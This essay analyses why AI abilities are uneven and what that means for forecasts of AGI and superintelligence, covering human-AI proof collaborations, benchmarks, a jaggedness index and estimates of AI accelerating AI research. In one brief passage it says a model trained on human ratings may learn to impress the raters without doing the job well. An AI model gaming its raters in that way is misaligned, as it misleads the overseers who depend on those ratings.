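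*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a four-page note in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach. He had a simplified "toy" problem in which two very different ideas worked well together, and he steered the project towards a part of the real problem that resembled it. Claude then supplied much of the technique.

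One step shows what this involved. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument needs expressions that are zero several times over at the same point, as x² is at x = 0. Mathematicians find such repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. The idea from the toy problem was to imitate the repetition with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed using √X lifts for primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

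Zinner (2026) points out in *The Order We Assumed* that the argument led into a branch of mathematics of which Alpöge says he has "little mastery". Alpöge couldn't have done Claude's part, and he released the proof before he fully understood it.

It is less certain that Claude couldn't have done Alpöge's part. Some evidence comes from August, when Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, had found a new result about it but no proof. Alpöge and a colleague examined that work only afterwards. In the successful attempt three months later, an expert steered Claude throughout. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude.

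But other things had changed since August. Claude had probably improved, and Alpöge's timeline begins with a related method that OpenAI published on 6 October. Adding Alpöge was very likely why the November attempt succeeded, so mathematicians were still useful on problems this hard. But nobody has shown that the same model would have failed without him.

### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Google DeepMind's work with the mathematician Carlo Pagano, published twelve days later, divided the labour differently. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. In one of them, for example,

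$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$$

A structure called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of this group. One of these, the 5-torsion, consists of the elements that give zero when you add five copies of them. They predicted that its average size is exactly 2 for the imaginary quadratic fields, which involve square roots of negative numbers. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they couldn't even show that the average has an upper limit.

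Cogentic got there in stages. It first came close to an upper limit, then proved that there is one, and finally proved that the average is exactly 2. Its main trick was to replace the condition 5x = 0 with two simpler ones:

$$2x = y, \qquad 2y = -x$$

Substituting the first into the second gives 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. The two simpler conditions made the problem about as manageable as the case of 3, although Cogentic still had to use methods from a distant area of mathematics to finish the count.

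Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the system made the discovery under Pagano's guidance. This guidance seems to have been lighter than Alpöge's. According to 新智元, the research team encouraged Cogentic to move from an upper limit to the exact value, but Pagano worked out the central idea by reading the finished proof. He then generalised it to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem, show that 3 divides the class number (the size of the class group) for a positive proportion of quadratic fields, and improve the best known limit for the case of 7.

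People therefore added little to the original problem beyond choosing it and asking for more, though Pagano's understanding added a lot to the later ones. People reportedly did even less in other work. Bauschard (2026) writes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Cogentic produced six papers in one day in November, including one on how fast a computer can factor whole numbers, and that Google says nobody was involved after the initial prompt.

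Sometimes an AI supplies the idea and people do the technical work. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck for a couple of years on the jamming problem, the question of how disordered materials suddenly become rigid. Lee (2026) reports in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that when they asked Claude, its proof was full of errors but took a promising approach, which they turned into a surprisingly simple solution. In biology, Zinner describes a laboratory pursuing an idea from Google's AI co-scientist about how certain pieces of DNA travel between bacteria. The researchers hadn't thought of the idea, but the AI couldn't do the experiments.

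People do not always supply the direction and AI the technique, which makes it harder to argue that AI will always need people for the same part of the work.

### Redesigning work around AI's weak links

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives a simple model of why an uneven machine can be so useful in a team. A project succeeds only if every step does, so when whoever is better at each step does it, the chance of success is

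$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max\{q_i^{H},\, q_i^{AI}\}$$

where the q's are the person's and the AI's chances of success at step i. With some invented numbers:

| Step | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an approach | 80% | 10% |
| Do the technical work | 5% | 90% |
| Check the result | 50% | 100% |
| Whole project | 2% | 9% |

If the person chooses the approach and the AI does the rest, they succeed 72% of the time, eight times as often as the AI alone. An AI that was moderately good at everything would gain much less from a partner.

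This works only if the steps can be separated. If nobody can choose the approach without also doing the technical work, the AI should do both, and the project succeeds 9% of the time with the person adding nothing. Many real jobs have steps that are hard to separate. In the consultants' brand problem, for example, reading the spreadsheet properly depended on understanding the interviews.

Coey argues that jobs needn't stay as messy as they are. People designed today's jobs before AI existed, and companies now have a strong incentive to split them into parts that they can hand over cleanly. An AI that could recognise which parts a person would do better, and pass on only those, would make this much cheaper. Coey also expects people to invent new sequences of tasks made up entirely of steps that AI does well, on which AI would be "superhumanly agentic" even if it still failed at ordinary jobs.

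The release of the Riemann proof looks like an early case of redesigning work around AI's weaknesses. A mathematician would normally write a readable proof for others to referee. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he skipped that step and published only the Lean code. This made the work easier to finish, but it gave other mathematicians certainty without an explanation. Companies that redesign jobs in this way may often lose something similar. Some work, such as bringing up a child, can't be redesigned into short tasks with automatic checks.

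Genewein and colleagues also expect the pressure to automate the remaining human steps to grow once AI does everything around them cheaply.

### Whether the pair or the machine is superhuman

The label "superhuman" should go to whatever someone would have to copy to reproduce the same quality of work. A scaffold is software, so a company that has one can run a thousand copies. That makes it reasonable to count the scaffold as part of the machine and call the whole system superhuman at formalising proofs. But the label covers only the kind of work the scaffold suits, since Cogentic's reviewers and ledger give it something like agency in mathematics but wouldn't help it run a shop.

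A human partner differs from a scaffold because nobody can copy a person such as Alpöge. As a pair, Alpöge and Claude were superhuman by any standard, since they proved the Riemann hypothesis after mathematicians had failed to for 167 years. Claude alone was superhuman only in the technical part. In the Cohen–Lenstra work, the AI was superhuman on its own in the original theorem, and jointly with Pagano in the results that followed.

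These verdicts could change if somebody gave each of a few dozen open problems to the same model twice with the same computing budget, once alone and once with an expert steering. If chess is a guide, the expert's contribution would shrink as the models improved, though human partners took twenty years to become useless to chess programs and mathematics seems to be moving much faster. Until models no longer need experts to steer them, the number of projects like the Riemann proof will depend on how many people can do the steering, however many copies of the model a company can run.

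## Why abilities are uneven and whether the gaps will close

How long AI will need human partners depends on whether its weak abilities catch up. Models have improved quickly at most of the weak abilities that researchers have built tests for, such as reading clocks. It is much less clear whether they also improve at things nobody has tested. Whether the gaps close depends partly on why AI abilities are uneven, and the usual explanations differ on which gaps will last.

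### Skills that are old in evolution

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do things people find hard, such as reasoning, but struggled with things people do without thinking, such as seeing. Morris and colleagues describe him as finding that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took a lot. The usual explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made them extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are still fairly bad at it, so it is easier for machines to outperform them.

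If this is right, AI should catch up last in perception and movement, and some results fit that prediction. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave models from around 2024 parts of a standard IQ test. The models mostly scored above 98% of people on vocabulary and working memory, but nearly all scored below 99% of people on visual puzzles.

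However, recognising faces is also an old skill, and computers are very good at it. Running a project for several years is about as recent in evolution as mathematics, so the paradox gives no reason to expect AI to be worse at it. The paradox is a useful guide to robots and vision, but it doesn't explain AI's weakness at long projects, which is the weakness that matters most to whether superhuman abilities arrive before general human-level AI.

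### What the training data contains

Models tend to be good at whatever their training data shows often. Advertisements almost always show watches set to 10:10, and image models copy this. For *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks. When the request didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When it gave three other times in digits, the 20 current models got all three right in only 34% of pictures. This rose to 75% when the request instead described the hands and included a drawing of a dial, so the models could draw other times but often didn't when given only digits.

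On this explanation, a gap closes when somebody collects or makes the missing data, and lasts where nobody can. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found a gap that might close this way. They wrote algebra puzzles about shapes on balanced scales, and presented the same kind of mathematics in either words or pictures. Over six versions of Google's Gemini, performance approached mastery on the word puzzles but improved much more slowly on the picture puzzles. They suspect the design of the models, but say that a shortage of visual training data might also be responsible. More pictures would help only if that shortage is part of the cause.

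Knowledge that nobody writes down is harder to supply. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, describes asking Claude how to build a community of newsletter subscribers. Claude recommended an always-open chat channel and called it low maintenance. Illingworth knew from twenty years of running communities that the channel would need constant attention, but few people record how draining such work is.

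### Tasks that a computer can check

Much of models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards approaches that produce right answers. It works best when a computer can check the answers quickly and reliably.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the difficulty of scoring some tasks as one reason to expect AI abilities to stay uneven. She points out that nobody has a good way to score a business strategy whose results take years to appear. Another of her examples is planning a child's summer around camps, reviews and friends' plans, which isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to score.

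This explanation predicts that AI will stay relatively weak at work that calls for judgement, which fits METR's finding that models design poor evaluations. Developers can use people's ratings as the score instead, but ratings are slow to collect, and a model may learn to impress the raters rather than do the job well.

However, models don't necessarily do a task well just because its answers are easy to check. Reading a clock has one right answer, yet in 2025 the best models misread most clocks. Developers could probably have trained models to read them earlier, but had little reason to. By contrast, developers might want to train models on business strategy and still not know how.

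### Learning after training

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so without notes it learns nothing lasting from its work. In *The Shape of AI*, on his blog One Useful Thing, Mollick calls this a major source of jaggedness. The lack of learning should leave AI weakest in jobs that depend on experience, and the gap should grow with the length of the job, so short tests would mostly miss it.

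Epoch AI measures this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. In the standard version of the test, a model plays ten times, takes notes as it goes, and is scored only on the last two games.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, models' scores stayed roughly flat however many games they played. Even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The models also tried few different decks of cards, even though eight of their ten games were purely for practice.

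By October the results had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one version of the test with ten games than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. Since GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median of the people Epoch tested and have occasionally matched the top scorers.

Better notes therefore partly make up for this weakness, even though the parameters still don't change. But the comparison involved only 13 people and one game, and playing it ten times for two to four hours each gives much less experience than a year in a job.

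Results like these also depend on the scaffold, the software used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, using OpenAI's own scaffold. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold that the test's organisers use for every company.

### The jaggedness index

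To find out whether the gaps are closing, researchers need a measure of unevenness. Morris and colleagues start with a z-score for each test, the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below people, limited to 3 either way:

$$z_i = \max\left(-3,\ \min\left(3,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here x is the model's result, and μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these scores across N tests:

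$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

where z̄ is their average. A model that is equally far above people on every test has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them.

For the school mathematics contest (marked out of 15) and the visual puzzles, the index works out as follows. The last column, which isn't in the original, shows what a perfect model would get:

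| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 15, z = 2.50 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% (22.8 points) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 100%, z = 1.57 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. The later model has a much lower index, so its abilities look more even.

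But the highest possible z-score on the mathematics contest is 2.50, so a model that could just manage every question would get the same result as one that could also prove the Riemann hypothesis. If both also solved all the visual puzzles, they would have the same index, 0.47, although the second model's abilities would be far more uneven. As models approach full marks on a set of tests, their profiles will tend to look smoother whether or not their abilities are evening out.

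This may already affect the example. Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.75 marks in mathematics, compared with 1.80 for its predecessor, and got 25% of the visual puzzles wrong, compared with 59%. Both are reductions of about 58%. By that measure the two abilities improved equally, and the index fell because there was little room left to improve in mathematics.

The indexes also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from contest entrants, who are much better at mathematics than most adults. Against typical adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indexes would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

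Morris and colleagues offer the two tests only as an illustration. Harder tests would raise the ceiling, but a human average can't be useful for problems that no person can solve.

### Reasons to expect lasting unevenness

Toner expects jaggedness to last partly because some tasks are hard to score, and partly because much of what a worker knows won't fit into a prompt. A colleague of hers manages the research centre's finances through several awkward university websites. Some of the official guidance is out of date, so the job depends on knowing whom to ask and staying on good terms with them. A program, by comparison, is already text that someone can paste into a prompt.

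Another reason is that some settings contain opponents. Criminals will try to trick an AI that handles a bank's customers, but an AI that helps with laboratory research doesn't face this problem. Physical work is a further obstacle, even in some jobs that look purely intellectual. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, but that advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

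Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all tasks. But she claims that different abilities will arrive at very different times, and that a lot can happen in between.

Mollick argues that even a small weakness in an AI system can keep people necessary. He describes a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews (thorough summaries of medical research), which would normally take about 12 years of work. But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1% of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them.

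AI companies also have a strong incentive to find and fix bottlenecks like this. Mollick calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the one problem holding back a whole technical system. Fixing it can bring sudden progress. For example, models could summarise a book well long before they could make good slides about it. When Google released a much better image generator, the slides improved at once.

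Mollick expects many more of these jumps, each leaving new gaps for people to fill. This is plausible, but it supports lasting jaggedness less than it seems to. If companies fix the most serious weaknesses first, the remaining ones should matter less and less, unless nobody knows how to fix them.

### Tests that models used to fail

One Useful Thing also reports the opposing view of the writer Tomas Pueyo. He argues that human ability is more or less fixed while AI's keeps growing, so AI will eventually surpass humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. This could happen without the profile becoming any smoother. If every z-score rose by 2, the jaggedness index would stay the same, but a weakness at −1 would become a strength at +1. The arrival of AGI depends on how high the weakest abilities are, which the index doesn't measure.

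Clock reading is the best-known weakness to have shrunk. When ClockBench, a test of 180 clock faces, came out in September 2025, people read 89.1% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3% and GPT-5 8.4%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still used clock reading as an example of jaggedness, contrasting a top score of 50.1% with the olympiad gold medal. By September 2026, Illingworth reports, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, against 90.7% for people. The gap had shrunk from 76 points to 24 in a year, although the organisers have rerun and expanded the test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

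General improvement doesn't seem to explain all of this. An earlier leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 28.9%, a much smaller gain than the two models showed on the visual puzzles. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while a version of GPT-5 set to reason at length scored 11.1%. Illingworth thinks the gap shrank because clock reading became a benchmark and anyone can generate unlimited labelled clocks. That seems likely, but developers haven't said how much they trained on clocks.

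Everyday reasoning has followed a similar course. SimpleBench asks trick questions about physical and social situations. Its organisers used to say on their website that ordinary people beat every model, but they have now crossed out that claim. Nine people averaged 83.7%, just ahead of Claude Fable's 81.9%.

Computer use shows how a gap can close on one test and reopen on another with longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an established test of tasks such as editing a file, which typically take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) replaced these with 108 tasks that take a median of 1.6 hours, and Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using messy receipts, bank records and an old web portal, and an email that arrives halfway through changes what it should do.

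However, it earned 54.8% of the available marks, so it must have earned about 43% of the marks on the tasks it failed to complete. The agents failed more at long-horizon agency than at computer use. They could click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

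Newer agents seem to do better. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports scores of 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for an agent called Sai in August. The improvement in two months was modest if those figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks, but very large if they count only completed tasks.

On short, easy questions, little of the gap remains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that ordinary people find simple but that at least one leading model had got wrong, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The five best models now answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When asked groups of four related questions four times each, they got every answer right for 85.8% of the groups on average. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, that figure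 would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The errors therefore cluster on particular questions, and 73% of them involve visual perception.

### The trend that would decide it

Rising scores on old tests could mean that general training eventually fills every gap, or that developers fix embarrassing weaknesses and leave the rest. Researchers can tell which by giving each new generation of models tests that its developers have never seen. If general training fills the gaps, each generation should start closer to the human level on new tests of ordinary work. Initial scores should instead stay about as low from one new test to the next, and rise only after each test is published, if developers are only patching known weaknesses.

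The evidence so far differs by kind of work. The best models did well on *Humanity's First Exam* from the start, although Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that models got wrong. On longer work, new tests still showed large gaps in mid-2026, and in November none of the six models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

First scores tend to be biased low, because people who design tests look for things that models can't do. A fairer series of tests would draw tasks at random from what people do at work and at home, keep them private, and use a new sample for each generation of models. The most informative results would be for long tasks that no program can check. If AI's scores on those kept rising towards a typical person's, Toner's main reason for expecting lasting gaps would no longer hold. If they stayed low while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, she would be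 right about the most important weakness.

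## What uneven progress does to forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

If AI's abilities stay uneven, a single date for AGI isn't very informative, because the abilities AGI covers could reach human level years apart. The best-known recent forecasts partly account for this by having AI become superhuman first at programming, then at AI research, and only later at everything else.

### The order in "AI 2027"

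*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI becomes first a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, and finally a superintelligence. Each stage speeds up the work needed for the next, so the scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

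This chain begins with superhuman skill in one occupation. AI comes to match a typical person at most things at some later point in the chain, but none of the stages marks that point.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now defines its milestones by the choices a company would make. An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

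Defining milestones this way avoids having to choose weights for different abilities. A company choosing between its engineers and its AI would let the AI's speed make up for its poor judgement to the extent that it does in practice. But no company actually has to make this choice, so outsiders may not be able to tell when AI has reached a milestone. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone also compares AI alone with people alone, so people could still add something to the AI's work after the AI had reached it.

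### How long the interval would be

Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence are hard to compare because they start from different points. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. *AI 2027* forecasts superintelligence a year after coding is automated. Tom Davidson's simple model, which Lifland and colleagues cite, predicts superintelligence about a year after November 2026, provided that better software alone can keep accelerating progress.

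The choice of definitions can matter more than any of these differences. In the earlier example of a machine with uneven knowledge, mathematics and agency, superintelligence came two years after AGI whenever both milestones used the same rule. If AGI depends on the average ability and superintelligence on the weakest, the gap is 6.8 years. If the rules are swapped, superintelligence arrives 2.8 years before AGI. People who agree about everything the machine will do could therefore give very different answers to a forecasting question that doesn't specify the rules.

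Even with fixed rules, unevenness can shorten the interval. If every ability reached human level together, all of them would still have to rise far above it. If most are already far above it, developers only have to improve the ones that have just caught up. Suppose the last ability to catch up normally doubles r times a year, and help from the machine's stronger abilities multiplies that rate by m. If superintelligence requires four times the human level, or two doublings, the interval in years is

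$$\frac{2}{r\,m}$$

An ability that doubles every year takes two years to double twice without help from AI, or six months if AI makes progress four times as fast. An ability that doubles every four years takes eight years without help. Uneven progress therefore shortens the interval between AGI and superintelligence only if the strong abilities help improve the weak one, or if developers concentrate on the weak one once they have little else to fix. Otherwise, whatever made an ability slow to reach human level may also slow its progress beyond that level.

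### Steps that AI might skip

Forecasters can also be wrong about which abilities AI needs to reach the next milestone. Zinner's February 2026 forecast listed milestones that an AI would have to reach by itself and treated some as prerequisites for others. By November he wondered how much of that order was necessary and how much only reflected the way people do research.

The ability to run a long project might be one of these unnecessary steps. In March, Cotra argued that few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Most large software projects are closer to collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

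Cotra thinks dividing a long project into tasks short enough for the agents probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. That is about 350 working hours, more than four times the length of the tasks the agents could do. Good division of labour would reduce the need for agents that can carry out long projects, but wouldn't remove it.

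Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By August the group had also started using other methods, partly because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

### AI that is superhuman only at AI research

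The strongest case for a practical reversal of the usual order goes like this:

1. AI becomes superhuman at AI research while it is still worse than ordinary people at many other things.
2. Many copies of it develop new training methods much faster than people could.
3. They use these methods to build a successor that is far better than people at virtually everything, including whatever the earlier system was bad at.
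4. The successor becomes an AGI and a superintelligence at the same time.

Every superintelligence would still be an AGI, but anyone waiting for AGI as a warning would get the warning too late.

But a system able to complete the first step might not be narrow. A lab's best researchers choose which questions to pursue, abandon projects that aren't working and manage others for months. An AI that did all this better than they do would have much of the judgement and long-horizon agency that current systems lack, so it might already count as an AGI by the typical-person standard. The route is more plausible if people still supply some of the judgement, or if the AI can run enough cheap experiments to make up for choosing them badly.

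The third step is also uncertain. Some abilities are weak because nobody has a good way to score them, and a faster researcher has the same problem. For example, a thousand new ways to train a model to run a business are of little use if it takes two years to find out which worked.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was already accelerating AI research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

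The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

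METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The public data are weaker. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate of progress, but unreleased models rule out that reading.

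The companies' own public statements can also be misleading. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the report that it had plausibly exceeded that factor, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated at a factor of 2, so whether the company had passed this milestone depended on a difference too small to measure.

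### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, although she didn't work on METR's study or see the redacted parts. AI improves through better methods and through more training compute, and researchers speed up only the methods. They also need compute for experiments. In the simple model she uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so making labour u times as productive speeds up the discovery of methods by √u. If methods normally account for a share s of progress, the overall pace is multiplied by

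$$a = (1-s) + s\sqrt{u}$$

With s at one half, this gives:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |

Cotra raises the last estimate to about 10, because researchers who make discoveries faster also run out of easy ones sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Both self-reports and counts of output can easily be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

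These results are good evidence that AI can have very large effects before it is general. People still did essential parts of the work, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

METR's results are weaker evidence for the step in which AI builds a successor without its weaknesses, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. If AI is doubling the rate of improvement only on such tasks, its capabilities are becoming more uneven and AGI may not arrive much sooner.

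### Google DeepMind's report

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved. Decrypt's coverage of the report adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

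Weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems.

The two statements may be compatible. By Cotra's formula, AI could double the productivity of Google's researchers but raise the overall pace by only about 20%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. AI might also be doing a lot of the research while progress stays steady, if the remaining discoveries are getting harder to make. Or the situation may have changed since the report. The company may also have emphasised different things, since it has a reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report and to play it up in an interview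 about its success.

Google's figures show that automating coding doesn't necessarily make progress much faster. This matters for the forecast in *AI 2027*, where each stage is supposed to speed up the next. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early tests that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

### The latest dates

The AI Futures Project revised its dates in both directions before METR's study. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year period from automated coding to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

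METR's study then changed the group's views considerably. In August even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Its forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland and colleagues give several estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

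| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's benefit to research per point of capability continues | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's recent automation trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's self-reported speed-up continues | Mid-2028 |

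"Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run, a form of the judgement that AI seems to lack. In the typical run behind the February date, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations AI had designed, so February is probably too early. The other dates don't all depend on this assumption, but most use the same few months of data from one company.

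The group also says that AI's acceleration of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. A few months earlier, it had found that measurable capabilities were behind the scenario. If both estimates are right, AI began to speed up research before it had the abilities the scenario's creators thought it would need.

### Separate dates for separate abilities

Forecasters could avoid many of these problems by giving a date for each ability instead of one for AGI. Each question would name a task, a human baseline and a way to decide the answer. For example:

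- When will fewer than 10% of code changes at Google need a person to steer or contribute?
- When will METR's staff choose AI-designed evaluations as often as those designed by colleagues, without knowing which are which?
- When will AI agents running small shops for a year, without human help, do as well as typical owners?
- When will AI do better than a lab's senior researchers at choosing which projects to fund, judged two years later?

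Separate forecasts for each ability wouldn't be enough to give a date for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five abilities a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If they all depend entirely on the same advance, there is a 50% chance that all five will arrive by then. If they are independent, that chance is only 3% (0.5⁵), although there is a 97% chance that at least one will arrive. The more independently the abilities develop, the earlier the first is likely to arrive and the later the last. Forecasters therefore also need to say how far they would revise their forecasts for the other abilities if one of them progressed.

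People who write forecasting questions could also ask directly about the order in which capabilities will arrive. A useful question would be whether AI will double the pace of research at two or more companies before it can run a shop for a year. They could also list several abilities and ask how long after an Automated Coder arrives the last of them will reach human level, with "never" and "before the Automated Coder" among the possible answers.

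Errors in specific forecasts can also be discovered quickly. Cotra found within two months that her January forecast about time horizons was wrong. Someone who had predicted only "AGI by 2030" would have had much less reason to revise that forecast, and might still be arguing long after 2030 about whether it had come true.
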